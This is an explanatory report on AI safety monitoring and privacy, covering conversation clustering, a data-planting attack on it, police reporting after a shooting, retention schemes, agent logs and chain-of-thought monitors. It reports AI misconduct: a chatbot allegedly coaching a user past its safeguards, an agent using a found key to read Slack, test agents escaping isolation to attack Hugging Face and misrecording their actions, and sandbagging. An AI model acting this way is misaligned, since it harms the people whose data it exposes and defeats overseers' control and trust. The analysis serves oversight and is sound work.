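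A report to the police is the last step. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to the Canadian government that the company's human reviewers decide whether a user has broken the rules and whether to make a report. By the time they make one, the user has lost all anonymity, since a report is useful only if the police can find the person.

### Which dangers need a history

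A single message can be enough to identify a danger, as with a request for instructions for making a nerve agent or a threat that names a victim and a date. A classifier can assess such a message without the user's other conversations, and the company can then delete it.

Repeated attempts are different. Anthropic gives the example of attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. If each variation has a chance p of getting through, the chance that at least one of N does is

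1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a safeguard stops 99.5% of attempts, an attacker who tries 500 times has about a 92% chance of getting through at least once. If the company blocked the account after 20 failed attempts, that chance would drop to about 10%. To do that, the company would need to store only a running count of failed attempts, and none of the text.

A record of past classifier scores doesn't help a monitor when every exchange looks harmless. OpenAI's head of product policy gave reporters an example, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either conversation might not raise the score, so to connect them the monitor needs at least a summary of what the person asked.

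Detecting stolen passwords also requires a history of requests, because a thief's requests stand out only against what the real customer normally does. Detecting groups of accounts that work together requires a history too. Anthropic's policy gives no figures for how many attacks a 30-day record reveals that a one-day record would miss. Those figures would help to show whether 30 days is necessary. An attacker who spreads the work over three months could escape detection with either record.

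### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic built Clio to learn from conversations without having analysts read them. A language model first summarises each conversation and is instructed to leave out private details. Another program then turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.

The software then groups nearby points with a standard method called k-means. It starts with k centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its summaries, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A second model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description, again without private details.

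Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model then reads the descriptions and removes any that still seem to reveal private information. Analysts see only the remaining descriptions, such as "assistance writing a dark comedy", and the number of conversations in each group. Tamkin and colleagues did not use differential privacy, which adds measured noise, because it is hard to apply to written descriptions.

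### Testing Clio's accuracy and privacy

In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned them to the right topic 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set of conversations about harmful topics, its accuracy was 84%. The drop may be partly because the model that wrote the conversations was evasive about such subjects. These results show that Clio can measure how common broad topics are, but they provide little evidence of how well it would find one dangerous conversation.

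In the privacy test on the 5,000 real conversations, about 10% of the originals contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. Another language model did the scoring, but it had been right on 98% of 1,237 examples prepared for the purpose. There were also far fewer group descriptions than conversations. If the average group held 50 conversations, there were about 100 descriptions, and finding no private information in 100 descriptions is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

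The main weakness of these tests is that nobody was trying to defeat Clio. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. They planted fake chats resembling an invented patient's chat, to bring its group up to the minimum size and manipulate the group's description. Knowing only the patient's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and when the attack gave an answer, it was almost always right. The attack succeeded less often when Clio analysed more chats.

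Anthropic has renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and begun to share its results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a 2026 pilot in which three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published groups and failed, though they recognised one popular software project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially.

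The audit doesn't settle the dispute, because the specialists worked from published results and didn't plant any chats. Anthropic considers planting possible but impractical, since an outsider would have to guess when a study was running and get past random sampling. Annamalai and colleagues reply that malicious users already send chats in very large numbers, and that someone close to a research team might know the timing. Larger groups would make the attack harder but wouldn't rule it out.

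### What groups reveal, and whom they hide

Grouping conversations works best against people who act together. Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke a rule on its own, but together they exposed a spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to get sexual role-play.

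Grouping conversations can also reveal a classifier's mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues looked for groups that the classifiers flagged often but another model rated harmless. They found people asking for help with their CVs, programmers working on network security, and players discussing the fighting strength of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. The classifiers also missed conversations, flagging only 31% of those in a group devoted to unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

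When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it switches off some of the tool's main protections. Clio keeps small groups of conversations and skips the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts and may then read the conversations. It is hard to ban someone without this access, but the privacy tests therefore apply only to Clio's use in research, not in enforcement. Grouping can still protect privacy in enforcement by directing reviewers to the conversations most worth reading.

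Anthropic warns that the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst" and overstate safety problems, partly because the instructions encourage the model to describe harm clearly. Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Anthropic took no automatic action against accounts on the basis of groups alone.

Unlike a spam network, a person planning violence may use only one account. If a group needed at least 50 accounts to appear in the research version, a danger found in 49 would be left out. If the person's chats resembled crime fiction, they could be grouped with those of thousands of harmless writers, and the group's description would fit the writers. Lowering the minimum wouldn't solve that second problem. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, so companies still have to look for such cases account by account.

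### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed two relatives at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself, the broadcaster DW reports. OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier. Staff reviewed the account and banned it in June 2025 but did not tell the police.

O'Leary wrote that staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning" at the time. OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered reporting the account, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some wanted to alert the police. Edelson is a law firm that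 represents plaintiffs, so it has an interest in the matter.

Monitoring worked for this account. The classifier flagged the right person, and people read what she had written. Longer retention or a more sensitive classifier would have changed nothing, because the company already had the information and decided that it wasn't enough. Any failure was in not acting on that information.

OpenAI also failed to detect that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account, although it had a system for recognising banned users who return. The company discovered the account after her name became public. The ban may have contributed to this failure, because it ended her use of the account that staff knew about, and they could no longer see what she did next.

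Catching banned users who return requires different data from judging what people write. The company has to keep something that identifies each banned user, such as a phone number or a face, and compare every new user with it. CIPL's *Designing for Safety* (2026), a paper from a policy centre that brought together companies and regulators, argues that short retention periods can prevent companies from doing this. It cites a dating platform where a video selfie at registration reportedly reduced users' exposure to accounts run by bad actors by about 60%. For an AI assistant, such a check would mean collecting the faces of hundreds of millions of people to recognise a small number of banned users.

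The assistant's own replies may also have been a problem. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), a magazine report alleged that ChatGPT told the attacker how to get round its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction, but the magazine did not describe its sources. A later report alleged that ChatGPT also gave advice on 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the attack (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). If that is true, refusing to help would have been a more direct safeguard than reporting the user, without reducing anyone's privacy.

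The reviewers' decision is hard to judge without the conversations they read. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the case, but The Canadian Press reported in October 2026 that the company was contesting the order. It is also unknown what the police would have done with a report in June 2025.

### Should companies report more people?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police, and the company has loosened its criteria for doing so. Reviewers can now report someone who has not mentioned a target, a means and a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now report the account. But the company reached that view knowing what happened, and a rule that flags this account will also flag many people who would never hurt anyone.

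A hypothetical service with 500 million users, 100 of whom are planning a serious attack, shows the scale of the problem. Suppose a classifier flags 90 of the 100 and only one in 10,000 of everyone else, which is still 50,000 people. Human reviewers then decide whom to report:

| Reviewers' threshold | Dangerous people reported | Other people reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
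| High | 72 | 500 | 12.6% |
| Low | about 86 | 5,000 | 1.7% |

The lower threshold adds reports of about 14 dangerous people and 4,500 others, or more than 300 mistaken reports for each additional dangerous person. Some people would consider that worthwhile if it prevented a school shooting. But the reports can prevent harm only if the police can pick out the dangerous people among 5,000 names.

The best argument for the lower threshold is that the police may be able to tell which of the people reported are dangerous. A company knows only what someone typed, while the police may know about earlier threats or guns in the house. Suppose police files contain a warning sign that is 20 times as common among dangerous people as among the others reported. For someone with that sign, the probability of danger rises from 1.7% to about 25%. An officer could act on that probability, though neither the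 chat nor the file alone would have justified acting.

Mistaken reports also cause harm. Armed officers may arrive at the home of someone who is ill and frightened, or who was writing a thriller, and a police record can last longer than any company's retention period. The classifier errors found using Clio suggest that some people would be reported just for playing a game.

People may also stop confiding in the assistant. Someone who has violent thoughts but doesn't want to act on them may have told no one else, and a good reply could lead them to a doctor or a helpline. In the example, reviewers report 80% of flagged dangerous people at the higher threshold and 95% at the lower one. If the lower threshold led more than about 16% of dangerous people to hide their intentions, the company would report fewer of them than before. It would also lose the chance to help people who were never dangerous.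 No one knows how many people would stop confiding in the assistant.

A company has options besides banning someone quietly and calling the police. It could keep a worrying account open with dangerous topics blocked, offer local help, and have a trained reviewer check the account again after a week. O'Leary promised better referrals to local helplines and periodic reviews of the classifiers' thresholds. Police forces could also tell companies how each report turned out. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's reports are closer to the first row of the table or the second.

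### Customers whose data are not kept

Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let an AI company store their conversations, so Anthropic's 30-day rule shut many of them out of its best models. Anthropic had expected the rule to be unpopular but called it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. OpenAI presented an alternative in August 2026 in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, and Anthropic announced its own in September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Both keep a history while moving it out of the AI company's reach:

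| Arrangement | Where the conversations are stored | Who receives alerts | What the AI company's staff can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or a cloud provider | Anthropic | Flagged conversations |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | The customer | Nothing, if the customer chooses fully automated review |
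| Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's key | The customer in full; OpenAI gets only the type and severity | Nothing, unless the customer shares it |

OpenAI's one exception is for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse, which it keeps for human review because American law requires companies to report such material.

Automatic detection need not get worse under these arrangements, since the software can analyse the same conversations. The response to alerts does change, because customers now have to staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A bank has good reason to act on a stolen password, but a company whose own managers are misusing the model has an incentive to ignore the alert. OpenAI would at least learn that something had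 happened and could suspend the customer. But it couldn't see whether the alert was false, so a security firm doing legitimate work might have to reveal its conversations to clear itself.

According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company is also letting eligible customers use several of these models with zero retention until the new system is ready. This applies only to the customers' own internal business applications, where misuse is probably rarer. Still, it suggests that Anthropic is willing to accept a gap in the history for customers it knows well.

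None of these arrangements covers ordinary consumers, so people who discuss a divorce or a diagnosis on a personal account get weaker technical protection than a bank's software team. One reason may be that only the company could handle alerts about a personal account, since it can't send them to a user who is planning a shooting.

### Safety checks in sealed hardware

Sealed hardware could narrow that gap by letting a provider run its checks on conversations that its staff can't read. The processor encrypts a program's memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it while the program runs. Before sending anything, the user's device requests a signed fingerprint of the program from the chip, a step called remote attestation. If the fingerprint matches a version that independent experts have inspected, the device releases the key to the conversation. The program then decrypts the conversation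 inside the chip, runs the assistant and the classifier, and outputs only the reply and an agreed safety signal.

The program works on readable text inside the chip, so it avoids the long delays of calculating with encrypted data. But users have to trust the chip's maker and the experts who inspected the program. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. Each update changes the program's fingerprint, so a company that needs to block a new attack within hours may have to wait for someone to inspect the new version.

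The hardware also doesn't determine when a person should read a conversation. A program could release the text only when its estimate of danger passed some limit, which would keep nearly all conversations private. But someone would have to set that limit, and reviewers who received the text would face the same decision that OpenAI's staff faced in June 2025.

### Estimating users' ages

Companies also monitor all their users to identify children. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it was building software to estimate whether people were under 18 from how they used ChatGPT, and that it would treat them as minors when it was unsure of their age. Its other protections for young people include parental controls (OpenAI, 2025).

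Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, and age-estimation software recognises 90% of them but also mistakes 10% of adults for minors. It then restricts 90 minors and 90 adults. An adult who wants the restrictions lifted has to prove their age, perhaps with an identity document or a selfie, which can reveal more than the estimate did. Setting the software to catch more minors would send more adults through that check. A check that runs on the user's own phone and sends only "over 18" would limit what the company learns. For some dangers, the company could give adults the same safe reply as children, so it would not need to know the user's age.

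## Records of AI agents that handle other people's data

An AI agent is a language model that can open files, send messages and run programs to complete a task. Its log can hold the instructions it received, its actions, the contents of the files it opened, and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting). Most of this log can be text that other people wrote, whereas a chatbot's record is largely what its user typed. If an office manager tells an agent to sort 200 emails, the log might include the words of 150 people who never used the agent and may not know it exists.

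The agent's log also holds a second copy of the data it handles, so a clinic that deletes a patient's email from its inbox may still have the text in the log. The logged reasoning can also contain personal information that nobody wrote down, for example if the agent infers from two unrelated messages that a receptionist is pregnant.

Agents sometimes open things without being asked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, describes a user who asked the model to find out why notifications were arriving twice. The model found a service's secret key and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat program, although nothing in the conversation permitted it to take the key. This happened in a simulation. In a real office, the agent's log would have included colleagues' messages, and whoever investigated the intrusion would have seen them too.

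### Three rules for a clinic's inbox

Suppose a clinic lets an agent manage its shared inbox but forbids it to write to outside addresses, delete messages without approval, or disclose diagnoses. The agent sorts the mail, drafts replies for staff to send, and passes requests on to colleagues.

To check the first two rules, a monitor needs only a short record of each action:

| Action | Message | Recipient | Approval | Verdict |
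|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send | 5012 | Reception | – | Allowed |
| Delete | 4987 | – | Nurse, for message 4987 | Allowed |
| Send | 5013 | Outside address | – | Breaks the first rule |
| Delete | 4990 | – | None | Breaks the second rule |

The record of the nurse's approval has to come from the program where the nurse gives it, because the agent could otherwise record an approval that nobody gave. The monitor also has to know who is on each mailing list, since an internal list may include an outside address. With this information, the clinic's mail server could refuse forbidden actions. An outside inspector could check the same record in encrypted form and learn only the verdicts.

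The third rule is harder to check. Because the agent can't write to anyone outside the clinic, this rule mainly protects patients from staff who have no need to know. "Mrs Hall's insulin is ready" reveals that she has diabetes without naming it, but the same message is harmless if it goes to her own doctor, so the monitor has to read the message and know who is treating whom. A human monitor would learn the diagnosis too, and a clinic that wants to avoid this has to trust a program to do the checking.

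Testing that program also requires people to read messages. Suppose the agent sends 400 messages a day, two of which wrongly disclose a diagnosis, and the program catches 90% of these disclosures but also flags 2% of the other messages. It flags about ten messages a day, of which roughly two are real disclosures, so a reviewer reads ten messages instead of 400. But the program also misses one disclosure every five days, and someone would have to read about 2,000 unflagged messages to find it. The clinic could instead plant invented disclosures about invented patients and count how many the program catches. This would expose nobody, though real disclosures may be subtler than invented ones.

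### What a monitor gains from reading the reasoning

Agents that misbehave often explain why in their written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives the example "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Without the reasoning, the transfer might look like an ordinary payment. Similarly, an email could instruct a clinic's agent to send a patient's file to the wrong colleague, and the agent's reasoning might show that it was obeying the email instead of the clinic's manager.

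OpenAI measured how much this helps. A model performed a task, and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what the first had done, such as whether it had cheated on a coding problem. The company compared three monitors:

| Monitor | Instructions | Actions and their results | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasoning only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Full context | Yes | Yes | Yes |

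The score is the share of misbehaviour that the monitor detects multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that detects 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that always raises an alarm scores zero.

Under ordinary conditions, both monitors that saw the reasoning did substantially better than the one that saw only actions. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for two small models that repeat part of their internal calculation. On a law task, however, the actions-only monitor scored between 96% and 99% for the larger model. For the smaller one, its score fell from 93% to 32% as the number of repetitions rose from four to eight.

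How much a monitor gains from reading an agent's reasoning also depends on the type of misbehaviour. OpenAI found that many types of severe misbehaviour involve actions destructive enough for a monitor to recognise without the reasoning. Deliberately poor work, however, can look like an honest failure from the actions alone. If the clinic's agent deleted the whole inbox, the action record would show it. If the agent quietly sorted complaints into the wrong folder, a monitor might need the reasoning to tell whether it had done so on purpose.

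Reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In OpenAI's coding tests, the reasoning-only monitor raised false alarms over shortcuts that a model had tried and then undone. In a test of whether a model had obtained the user's consent, the same monitor was sometimes wrong because the user gave approval in a later message that the monitor had no access to. For the clinic's second rule, the list of approvals would be better evidence than the reasoning.

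These results are seriously limited as a guide to protecting bystanders, because OpenAI's actions-only monitor received everything the agent's tools returned. At the clinic, that would include the full text of each email the agent opened. The tests therefore don't show how well a monitor would do with only addresses, action types and approvals. They do suggest that a monitor may do better with the reasoning and without the files than the other way round. Withholding them could also expose fewer people, as long as the reasoning doesn't quote the files at length.

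The benefit of reading an agent's reasoning varies between models. GPT-6 Astra tends to write shorter, less informative reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On average, monitors that saw the reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol, while the monitor that saw only actions did better, so the benefit of seeing the reasoning shrank. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, argue that developers should report this benefit regularly. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish some version of it, but use different tasks and measures, so the companies are hard to compare. An organisation that justifies reading an agent's reasoning with figures for an older model should check whether they still hold.

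Another decision is when a person should look at what the monitor flags. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks of its own employees with Astra and had a monitor grade the results. It flagged 34 as serious and gave lower-severity flags to another 13.6%. If people reviewed every flag instead of only the serious ones, they would open about one log in seven instead of one in 1,600, and would see whatever those logs contained about other people.

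OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company now monitors all external use of Astra in which the model uses tools. Both the customer and software at OpenAI may therefore check an agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, says the software runs alongside the agent and can stop a conversation, but does not undo what the agent has already done. A rule such as "never delete without approval" is therefore safer if the mail server blocks unapproved deletions.

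### What outside investigators needed

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which agents were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Three outside investigators then spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

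For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers and could request more data, but they could not search the company's systems themselves.

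The action records could show that the agents had broken into Hugging Face, and their written reasoning helped explain why. The agents seemed to want mainly to learn how the test was scored, and to care less about stealing the answers. Airline investigators have no comparable record of a pilot's motives. However, an agent's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its actions.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, but this set was too narrow. After METR pointed out the gaps, the company searched for every agent that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 more transcripts, some of them duplicates. The investigators then revised their report substantially. They had at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's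 name.

The investigators had both the messages on the board and the agents' transcripts, so they could check for missing evidence. They picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. In at least 7% of the transcripts, the agents had deliberately misrecorded actions. An organisation that wants a reliable log should therefore keep a second record that the agent can't access.

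Nobody could have read all this in six days, so AI agents did most of the reading and picked out passages for the investigators. At a clinic, using agents this way would limit how many patients' emails a person had to see. But METR found its AI agents often unreliable, and one missed a large amount of data for some time before anyone noticed, so having fewer human readers may lead to more mistakes about what happened.

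OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. Still, unlike the NTSB with cockpit transcripts, METR had to negotiate what it could publish with the company it was investigating. METR acknowledges that it considered how its report might affect companies' willingness to invite investigators in future.

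The transcripts came from security tests, so they probably contained much less personal information than a clinic's would. If the clinic's agent caused a similar incident, outsiders might need patients' emails to understand it. Keeping such records doesn't guarantee that anyone will use them in time. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI thinks its monitoring of reasoning would probably have caught the July activity if it had been running. OpenAI had the evidence but looked at it too late, as Uber did with its footage of its operator in Tempe.

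### Logging duties in European law

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act will require some organisations to keep logs of "high-risk" systems and oversee them. These include systems that evaluate workers or triage emergency patients. An agent that only sorts a clinic's mail probably doesn't count as high-risk, but it could if the clinic also used it to rank emergency patients or to assign work according to how quickly each receptionist answers.

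| Article | Who has the duty | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system | Make it automatically record events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 14 | The provider | Design it so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system | Assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its operation, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months; employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using it at work |

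The Act's ban on inferring emotions in the workplace already applies, but these duties do not yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products such as medical devices.

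Article 12 requires a log to record events relevant to the article's purposes, but not every email or the agent's full reasoning, so the short action record can be used where that is enough. Article 14 can require more. A nurse who approves a deletion needs to see the message, because otherwise her approval is a formality. But she needs to see it only at that moment, so the log doesn't have to keep a copy for six months.

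The GDPR applies alongside the Act, so data minimisation covers the log too, and health data must meet stricter conditions. The six-month minimum in Articles 19 and 26 does not apply if data protection law provides otherwise. The clinic can most easily comply with both laws by storing the list of actions separately from copies of emails, keeping the list for six months and deleting the copies sooner. The 2026 amendment extended the legal basis for some processing of personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Checking whether an agent disclosed a diagnosis is a different purpose, so the clinic would need another legal basis for it.

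Articles 19 and 26 require each organisation to keep only the logs it controls, for at least six months. An AI company that stores nothing therefore has little to keep, and the duty falls mainly on the customer. A log that the AI company deletes after 30 days wouldn't meet the six-month minimum.

The notice to workers doesn't cover patients. Under another part of Article 26, deployers must tell people when certain high-risk systems make or help make decisions about them. That would include patients whom an agent ranks, but not a patient's sister whose drinking problem someone mentions in an email. The GDPR generally requires organisations to inform people whose data they obtain from others, but it has exceptions, for example where this would take disproportionate effort, so the sister may never learn that she is in the log.

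### Ways to make the log reveal less

The clinic could redact the log, delete it quickly, limit who can open it, or keep it in its own systems. Each protection weakens different uses of the record:

| Protection | Immediate intervention | Measuring accuracy | Investigating incidents | Improving the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction of the stored log | No effect | Weakened where identity matters | Weakened | Slightly weakened |
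| Short retention | No effect | Weakened for rare failures | Severely weakened | Weakened |
| Tiered access | May be slower | Little effect if testers have access | May be slower | Weakened if engineers lack access |
| Review in the customer's systems | Depends on the customer's staff | Weakened for the AI company | Weakened for outsiders | Severely weakened for the AI company |

Software can do much of the redaction. AiNews' *OpenAI Privacy Filter Redacts Personal Data Before AI Processing* describes a standalone model that finds and masks personal details in text, such as names, email addresses, account numbers and passwords. The clinic could mask passwords with almost no loss to investigations, because investigators need to know that the agent used a password but not what it was. Masking every email address would remove the evidence needed to check the first rule, so the clinic could instead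 replace each address with a consistent label such as "outside address 3". If names were masked too, a reviewer could tell whether a message about insulin went to the patient's own doctor only if the labels showed who was treating whom. Even after redaction, a message about "the headteacher's wife" may identify her in a small town.

Redacting messages before the live check also makes it harder to intervene immediately, so the clinic should run the check on the original message and redact only the stored copy.

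Short retention would have damaged METR's investigation. If OpenAI had deleted every transcript after 30 days, the last ones from the attack would have been gone by 12 August, three days before the visit for which it supplied the fuller set. The usual remedy is to suspend deletion when someone discovers an incident. Anthropic, for instance, makes an exception to its 30-day deletion for safety investigations. But the suspension has to cover more than the records that look relevant at first. If OpenAI had preserved only the original 285 transcripts, it would have lost most of the evidence. The clinic would therefore have to suspend deletion of the agent's whole log for the period, even though that keeps many uninvolved patients' emails for longer.

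Tiered access keeps the evidence but gives each person only what their task requires. The clinic's reviewer could start with the action record, open a single message if it raised an alarm, and need a second person's approval to open the rest. Davies and Bearman propose something similar for raw reasoning, which they would open to qualified outsiders such as governments and accredited researchers. They point out that reasoning can reveal dangerous information or help competitors train their own models, and patients' privacy is another good reason for limits. They also cite Google DeepMind's statement that it may share raw reasoning when this is proportionate to a specific assurance objective, a condition similar to the test European law applies to surveillance.

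Requiring a reviewer to get permission before reading an agent's log causes delay. If the agent is sending diagnoses to the wrong people at two in the morning, the reviewer should be able to stop it before getting that permission. The right to stop an agent can therefore be much broader than the right to read its log, because a mistaken stop delays the clinic's work but doesn't expose anyone's private information.

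When customers review an agent's records in their own systems, patients' emails stay away from the AI company's staff. The arrangements AI companies offer for detecting misuse can work for agents too, and OpenAI says its version is also meant to detect agents that carry on after being told to stop. The customer then has to do most of the investigating. An OpenAI alert identifies the request and may give a category of concern, but the reason can be blank, including for customers whose data OpenAI does not retain. OpenAI warns that its alerts are not a complete audit history and tells customers to keep the records they need. A hospital group may have staff who can do this, but a clinic with two receptionists probably doesn't.

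The clinic may also prefer not to report an alert, and even an honest clinic sees only its own incidents. If the same fault caused one wrongful deletion a year at each of 500 clinics, each clinic would see only one mistake a year, and only the developer could notice the pattern. A signal that gave just the type and severity of each incident would let the developer count incidents without seeing any patient's email. To find the cause, its engineers would still need at least one clinic to show them a log.
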